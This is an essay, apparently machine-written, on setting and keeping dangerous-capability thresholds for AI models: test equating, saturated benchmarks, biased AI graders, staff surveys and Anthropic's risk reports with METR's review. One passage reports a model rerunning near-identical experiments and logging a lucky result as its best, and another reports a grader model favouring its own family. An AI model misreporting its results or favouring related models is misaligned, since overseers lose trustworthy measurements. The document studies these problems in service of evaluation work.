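AI tests are likely to have trouble meeting the requirement about groups. Claude models are relatively stronger at coding than at working with images, so an evaluator who used only Claude models to convert a threshold from a coding test to an image test would get a lower threshold than one who used other companies' models.

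When tests fail these requirements, evaluators can still link their scores in weaker ways. A concordance matches the scores that the same proportion of a group reached on each test. American universities use one to compare applicants who took the SAT with those who took the ACT, although the exams differ in content. A concordance based on one group might not hold for another.

Evaluators can also predict a model's score on one test from its score on another, but predicting forward and then back does not return the original score. If the correlation between two tests is 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on the first should be about 1.6 above average on the second. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28, not 2. A developer that used such predictions to carry its cut score through several tests would move it closer to the average each time.

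In the late 1990s the US Congress asked whether a single scale could link commercial and state achievement tests. The National Research Council concluded in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that this was not feasible, because the tests differed too much in content, format and use. Indexes that combine hundreds of AI benchmarks also put different tests on one scale, and those tests are arguably more varied. The indexes can still summarise general progress, but that is a poor reason to transfer a cut score for a dangerous ability from one benchmark to another.

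### IQ norms that go out of date

An IQ score compares a person with a sample of people who took the test when its publisher set the norms. James Flynn reported in 1984 that Americans' performance had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Later studies found similar gains in many other countries, and psychologists call the rise the Flynn effect.

Because of these gains, fewer people score below a fixed cutoff as the norms get older. At 0.3 points a year, the population averages 106 on norms that are 20 years old. An IQ of 70, a cutoff that American courts have argued over, is then 36 points below average instead of 30, and the share of people below it falls from 2.3% to 0.8%. When the publisher issues new norms, the share returns to 2.3%, although nobody's ability has changed.

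In 2003, Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci found this effect in the records of nearly 9,000 American special education assessments. Children near the cutoff lost an average of 5.6 points when psychologists retested them on a version with new norms. They were more likely to receive a diagnosis of intellectual disability than similar children who took the old version again.

New norms keep the cutoff at the same rank in the population, while old norms keep it closer to the same performance on the questions. The better choice depends on whether the decision is about a person's rank or what the person can do.

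A dangerous-capability threshold should depend on what the model can do. If a developer required safeguards only for the top tenth of current models, the capability needed to trigger them would rise with each new generation. Human baselines can move too. If Anthropic repeated its RNA design task with more skilled specialists, perhaps because they had learned from AI, the 75th-percentile mark would rise, and a model could fall below it without becoming less dangerous. Anthropic's written weapons thresholds avoid this problem by using a fixed 2023 baseline.

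### An index that shifts with each update

Anthropic's index, the AECI, is not directly comparable with Epoch's because the internal and public results behind it share only a small number of tests and models. Both indexes score Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but that does not mean their scores for other models will match.

Earlier models' scores on the AECI also change, because Anthropic adds new evaluations and refits the whole index for each update.

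| Model | July 2026 card | September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not yet tested | 161.98 |

These shifts are well within the error ranges, but they would matter for a fixed threshold. Mythos 5 would have been above a threshold of 160 in July and below it in September. Someone who compared the new score for Mythos 5.1 with the July score for Opus 5 would also rank the two models in the wrong order.

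Refitting all the models together makes sense for estimating a trend. A developer that wanted to set a threshold on such an index could define it by a reference model, such as "at least as capable as Mythos 5", and recalculate the threshold score at each update.

### Running out of hard questions

An index can measure a model precisely only if it includes tests of suitable difficulty for that model. In an item response model with equal slopes, the information from an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.05 when p is 95%, and about 0.01 when p is 99%. About 25 questions that a model gets right 99% of the time therefore provide as much information as one it gets right half the time. This is why the shortage of hard benchmarks made Mythos Preview's AECI score so imprecise. Anthropic considered the choice of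 benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty in the score.

A test is saturated when strong models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges, and it solved each one in all ten attempts.

A test with no maximum score can still record improvement after its threshold has stopped being useful. In one test, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's threshold was a 4-fold speedup, which corresponded to four to eight hours of human work. Opus 4.5 achieved a 16.5-fold speedup, Opus 4.6 34-fold and Mythos Preview 51.9-fold. All three were so far above the threshold that the test could still rank them but could not help show whether any of them lacked a dangerous level of research ability.

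In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had less confidence in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete research tests were saturated and because there were early signs of acceleration. It did not run the saturated tests on Mythos 5.1. It had already come to rely mainly on other evidence, such as a survey of 16 staff for Opus 4.6, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined.

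One replacement is CoBench, which gives a model a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages. The model must find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2.

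Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which makes the test last longer but changes what 85% means. Suppose Anthropic removed 40 of 100 problems. A score of 85% on the remaining 60 is 51 problems, so a model that could also solve the 40 removed problems would have scored 91% on the original set. If Anthropic later removed 20 more that a newer model had mastered, 85% would equal 94% on the original set. The filter also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage against other models, which might have failed some of the removed problems.

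By September, Anthropic had added more problems, and it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with August's. It kept the 85% mark because it did not expect the additions to affect scores much. Reporting each model's score on the August problems alone would let readers check that expectation, since both versions of the test include those problems.

### Whether a question measures the same thing in people and models

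Equating a test for different groups of people, or setting a cut score for models from human results, assumes measurement invariance. A question is invariant if

P(right answer | ability, person) = P(right answer | ability, model)

at every level of ability. In other words, if a person and a model have the same amount of the ability in question, they must have the same chance of answering correctly.

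The Flynn effect shows that this can fail even between generations of people. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five comparisons between older and newer groups of test-takers. They found that a general rise in the underlying abilities could not explain the pattern of gains, because scores had risen too much on some subtests relative to others. Two people who took the test in different decades and got the same total score might therefore have different abilities.

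The differences between people and AI models are likely to be larger. Suppose that half of a test's questions require recall and half require interpreting figures. Typical experts get 60% of each kind right, while a model gets 85% of the recall questions and 35% of the others right, so both score 60% overall. If a new version has 80% recall questions, the experts still score 60%, but the model scores 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 35 = 75%. An evaluator who used the experts' results to equate the two versions would leave the cut at 60, and the model would score 15 points above it without having improved.

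Anthropic's time equivalents rely on the same assumption. Mythos Preview made code run 399 times faster on the code-speeding test, a result Anthropic equates with more than 40 hours of human work. A person who could do this would presumably also know how to check whether code had become faster. But in an optimisation task at Anthropic, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky result as its new best. The speedup on the test was real, but it did not imply the other skills that usually accompany it in people.

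Training can widen this gap. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did particularly well at training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, but performed below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. METR thought Anthropic might have optimised the model's training for tasks like training the small model. METR later called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, based largely on the same task, but limited this conclusion to tasks whose results can be verified.

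Human results are still informative, because the same questions are often hard for both people and models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' success rates fall on addition problems and anagrams that are harder for people. An evaluator can test for invariance by comparing human and model results on each question and looking for any that are unexpectedly easy or hard for one group.

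### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues point out that a human baseline for a whole benchmark loses most of its use when a harder benchmark replaces it. They propose attaching the human comparison to each question. A question's level is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Because the levels do not depend on a particular benchmark, evaluators could in principle use them to compare results from old and new tests.

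The researchers use 18 separate scales for different kinds of reasoning and knowledge. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers start from published results such as the international PISA and TIMSS school assessments. A language model then estimates how the world's population would do, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. The researchers checked this method by using results from subgroups to predict those of everyone who had taken a test. The best version made small errors and mostly ranked the questions correctly by difficulty. This is encouraging, but it does not check the much larger step from test-takers to the whole world.

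Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale. The scale has a meaningful zero, because everyone succeeds at level 0. But a level 4 question is "twice" a level 2 question only in the sense that one person in 10,000 can answer it instead of one in 100. That doesn't mean answering it takes twice the ability. The levels also need a date, because the share of people who can answer a question can change. If that share rises from 10% to 20%, the question's level falls from 1 to 0.7.

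The scale is least reliable for the abilities that matter most to safety frameworks. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. If 300 of the world's 8 billion people have it, that is about one in 27 million, or level 7.4 with a base of 10. School tests provide almost no information about differences at that level, and the researchers' rubrics put everything from level 5 up in a single category.

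### Bias in automatic graders

The grader is part of the test, and developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed results from MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had compared pairs of answers. GPT-4 favoured longer answers and those from models in its own family. The estimated family effect was 0.411 in log odds, which means a model related to the grader would win about 60% of comparisons with an equally good unrelated model. Correcting for these biases changed the order of about a tenth of the pairs of models.

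They describe the family effect as a violation of measurement invariance because equally good answers get different results depending on who wrote them. Collecting more comparisons with the same grader would narrow the error range but leave the estimate biased.

Graders also differ in how strict they are, which matters for fixed thresholds like the 85% on CoBench, where a model does the grading. If a developer switches to a stricter grader that lowers the log odds of accepting an answer by 0.5, a model that scored 85% would score about 77% for the same work. Before switching, the developer could have both graders mark a stored set of old answers, which would serve the same purpose as anchor questions, and use the difference to adjust the threshold.

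## Binding rules or expert judgement

Even with an up-to-date cut score, a developer must still decide what to do when a model reaches it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's internal sets of AI research tasks. The designer of the tasks had set 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic nevertheless judged in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that Opus 4.6 was not at that level, and rated the risk from automated research as very low.

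Anthropic could have used the 0.6 mark in three ways.

| Use of the cut score | What follows from 0.613 |
|---|---|
| It decides | Anthropic treats the model as equal to an entry-level researcher and applies the matching safeguards |
| It triggers a review | Anthropic must carry out a slower, costlier investigation before it reaches a verdict |
| It is one piece of evidence | Anthropic weighs the score with everything else it knows, and may conclude that the model falls short |

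Anthropic treated the score as evidence. Critics of the company's approach would like at least some scores to decide.

### The case for letting the score decide

A developer testing a finished model has already spent a great deal of money on it, and a competitor may be about to release a similar one. The people who interpret the results therefore have reasons to decide that a score just over the line does not matter. Committing to a rule before they see the results gives them less room to talk themselves out of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that, for outsiders, the purpose of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels was to bind the company, which would have to take an expensive step it had promised or admit that it had not.

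Outsiders can also check whether a company followed a rule, since anyone can see that a score of 0.613 is above a threshold of 0.6, but they can't check the company's overall impression of a model.

A common rule would also treat competitors equally. If each developer decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough, the most lenient one gains an advantage. thezvi points out that even people who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. thezvi also concedes that giving the decision to a government is dangerous, because officials could use a veto over releases as leverage.

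Research in psychology provides another argument for rules. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well trained professionals and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a student would fail or a prisoner would reoffend. In almost every study the formula did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people in 6% to 16%.

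One of these formulas is very close to a cut score. In 1965 Lewis Goldberg proposed a rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. The rule adds a patient's scores on three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. It was right about 70% of the time, while the best of 29 human judges who saw the same answers was right 67% of the time. The rule did better partly because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a tired or distracted person may not.

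### Rules need outcomes, and so do experts

Goldberg could choose 45 as the cutoff and count how often it was wrong because he had each patient's eventual diagnosis. The other studies also had outcomes to compare with the predictions. No comparable record exists for catastrophic risks from AI, so the research doesn't show that Anthropic's threshold of 0.6 is a better guide than its staff's opinion.

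The research on judgement gives no more support to the staff than to a fixed rule. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in a 2009 paper that it becomes reliable when a situation has regular patterns and people have had the chance to learn them from feedback. People who judge whether a new AI model could cause a catastrophe have had no such feedback. Meehl's work is still a reason not to assume that experienced people must do better than a crude rule.

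Some judgements about AI can be checked against outcomes. Anthropic has asked its employees whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company could compare such forecasts with what happened and learn whose forecasts to rely on. The comparison would be imperfect, because developers often stop improving the tools for one model when they get a better one.

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for this fact, so a sensible person would ignore its prediction. AI evaluators also come across facts that a score doesn't account for. If they learn that a model got its answers from leaked test data, for example, they would be foolish to let its score stand.

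People who are allowed to overrule a rule make too many exceptions. Suppose a rule is right in 90 cases out of 100, and experts may overrule it. They correct 6 of its 10 mistakes but also overrule it in 9 of the cases it had right. The combined result is right in 87 cases, fewer than the rule alone, even though the experts had a reason for every exception. A developer could guard against this by allowing exceptions only for reasons it listed in advance, such as leaked answers or a faulty grader.

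A binding rule applies even when it is wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached a specified level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that models at that level did not need them. The same policy required a full set of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once finished these tests three days late because its staff were improving their methods, which made the results better. It then extended the interval to six months.

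Developers therefore need a way to change bad rules. thezvi accepts this but wants much stronger justification for changes made while a result is pending. In a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case "should not count", and accept some real drawbacks from doing so. Otherwise, people rushing to release a model will keep finding reasons to treat their case as an exception. This is a good argument where honouring the threshold delays a release by a few weeks. It is weaker where following a mistaken rule would be dangerous, for example if the rule kept a security tool from people defending against an attack.

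### A score that starts an inquiry

A score too crude to settle a deployment decision can still help a developer choose which models to investigate. Suppose a developer tests 20 models and versions a year, of which 2 are dangerous. A quick test flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, so it flags about 9 of the 20. If every flagged model got safeguards, about 7 safe models a year would get unnecessary ones. If a flag only triggered an investigation, the developer would investigate about 9 models a year instead of all 20, and the quick test would miss a dangerous model about once in ten years.

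A threshold that triggers further investigation should be set low, because the investigation can correct a false alarm but not a miss. Similarly, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Hall v. Florida*, a court must hear other evidence before deciding a prisoner's claim of intellectual disability if the margin of error around the prisoner's IQ score reaches 70. A test for faster AI progress that often raises false alarms can also be useful for triggering an investigation, but not for deciding whether progress has sped up.

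According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, Anthropic changed its 2023 threshold for self-copying so that a model reaching it would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of those safeguards.

A trigger stops being useful when every model sets it off. All of Anthropic's recent models exceed the expert average on the image-based virology questions, and by February 2026 the company reported these scores only to show the trend. The investigation that follows a trigger may also be inconclusive. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory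 trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time they came in, more powerful models were available.

A developer that uses a score to trigger an investigation also has to decide what happens during the investigation. It could commit to keeping safeguards in place until experts clear the model. The developer would then have to follow a fixed procedure whenever a score triggered it, but experts would still make the final judgement.

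### Safeguards before proof

OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and carry out tasks for a user. In its system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High capability, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole cyberattack.

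Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. It concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them.

Under a precautionary classification, the developer adds safeguards without waiting for proof of danger and leaves them out only if it has good evidence that the model is safe. This is sensible when safeguards impose little burden and the possible harm is enormous, even if the model is probably harmless.

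Precaution is harder when safeguards are expensive. Anthropic reports that it could apply ASL-3 protections on its own at reasonable cost, but might not be able to at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that describes the strongest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". If the only adequate safeguard is to stop development, a company will want to know whether the model has really crossed the threshold.

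Anthropic found another limit to precaution. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. But a company can restrict its own model on suspicion alone, and it may then have little evidence to show others. Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty left it with a "weak external case" for action across the industry.

When a developer treats a model as High, readers may assume it found the model dangerous, although it may only have been unable to rule this out. The developer should therefore state publicly which it means, especially if other people will use its classifications to judge whether a test works.

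### Anthropic's move to risk reports

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy, published in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

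In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that tests specified in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, saying that three problems together had made the old approach hard to sustain. First, it had found capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and had been unsure whether some models had passed them. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

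The new policy still describes dangerous capabilities in words, but no longer attaches a fixed list of safeguards to each future level. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report covers how harm could occur, what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards the company uses, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

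Anthropic still promises to delay models in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. It will hold back a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also do so if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and it has not yet matched their protections. thezvi notes that these conditions omit what may be the most likely situation, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards.

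A report on overall risk has advantages over a pass mark. It can take account of safeguards, access and outside defences, which a capability score leaves out. A company also has less reason to hide bad news if reporting it does not force the company to stop. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first, but was grateful for them after reading the August 2026 report, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

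The disadvantage is that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is good enough. thezvi criticised the February policy on the grounds that a company can always produce a safety argument that convinces itself if a release matters enough to it. Anthropic recognises part of this problem, writing in the policy that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's and that outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

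Even a threshold defined in words has been hard to keep unchanged. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 to clarify that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. It reworded the threshold again in July, after discussing a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold. It admits in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

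### Asking the staff

As models reached the top scores on its research tests, Anthropic relied more on the judgement of people who used the models. For Opus 4.5, it decided in advance that it would conclude the model had not reached the capability threshold if most of the employees it surveyed thought the model could not do a junior researcher's job, and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

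Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a model could meet this standard and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the employees thought the model could do the job, that would be substantial evidence that it could. He recommended lowering the mark, publishing the questions, and giving employees at least a week or two of access to the model before they answered. He agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, but mainly because of other evidence, such as METR's tests and the model's similarity to earlier ones.

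An invented example shows how much the cutoff matters. Suppose 18 employees independently judge whether a model can do the job. If it can, each has a 40% chance of noticing and saying so. If it can't, each has a 5% chance of wrongly saying that it can.

| Rule for clearing the model | Capable model cleared | Incapable model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees say it can't do the job | 74% | almost never |
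| No more than 3 of 18 say it can | 3% | 1% |

A majority vote would clear most capable models. A result of four employees out of 18 is far short of a majority, but on these assumptions it is over six times as likely with a capable model as with an incapable one. Colleagues who discuss a model with one another don't answer independently, so real answers would provide less evidence than this.

In Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.5, nobody said the model could replace an entry-level researcher. In the survey about Claude Mythos Preview, 1 of 18 respondents thought the model already could. One such answer is weak evidence, since that person may have misread the question or have a job that is unusually easy to replace. A company that used the survey as a trigger could give the model that person's tasks to see whether it could do them.

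For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff, deliberately including people in infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as heavy users. It asked whether, with three months of improvements to its tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Staff said the model's two main gaps were that it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. This wide range suggests that they had very different jobs in mind, or different ideas of productivity.

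### METR's review of the February report

In May 2026, METR published its original review of the part of the February Risk Report that dealt with automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It was reassured by its own tests of the model, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field of research.

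Most of METR's criticisms concerned the staff survey, and the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives its reasons in full. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

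Five of the 16 employees did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but worried that people might feel obliged to give a reassuring answer in conversation.

Following up with only one side can bias a survey even without pressure. Suppose 5 people say the model could do the job and 11 say it couldn't, and a conversation leads 40% of people on either side to change their minds. If the company talks only to the 5, 3 people end up thinking the model could do the job. If it talks to everyone, about 7 do.

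The wording may also have influenced people's answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the safeguards at stake, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those developers overestimated AI, while the framing of Anthropic's survey could lead people to underestimate it, so it is hard to say which way the survey's result was wrong, if it was.

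METR had two objections that a perfect survey would not resolve. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research, but AI could greatly accelerate progress before that point, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

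The review also found a reporting error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five it contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR's more accurate version, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

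METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so in the updated review it removed its objection to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It still considered the evidence inadequate. The correction affected one answer out of 16, but METR could not have found the mistake without access to Anthropic's internal documents.

METR was not fully independent in this review because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly that a review was under way, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. thezvi notes that the Trust did not request a review of the August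 report, in which Anthropic was less confident about automated research than it had been in February.

### Grading the companies' frameworks

In late 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit organisation, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

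The researchers describe 54% as triple the median, but that multiple depends on their choice of criteria, as with any rubric. They acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement and that they graded companies' promises, not how well the companies kept them. Their reasons for each grade are more useful than the totals because they let a company see which commitment is missing.

They want each company to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. The company would then choose measurable signs of danger and pair each with a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model reaches one of these danger thresholds, the safeguards must meet the paired standard, and if they can't, the company pauses. The thresholds should include a safety margin, and the company should explain why each pair would keep the risk within its limit.

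Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably, and described major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues conclude that such frameworks may help companies improve their own practices but give outsiders little basis for holding them to account.

This proposal requires more precision than anyone can yet justify, since experts disagree widely about the probability of harm at a given score. But a stated limit can be useful without being exactly right. If a company raised its written limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, everyone would see that it had become more tolerant of risk, whereas a change from "low" to "acceptable" would be much harder to interpret.

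The law may discourage companies from being so specific. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to pause at a score of 80% is far easier to break than a promise to consider pausing where appropriate. Unless regulators set a minimum for how specific a framework must be, the companies that make the clearest commitments will take on the greatest legal risk.
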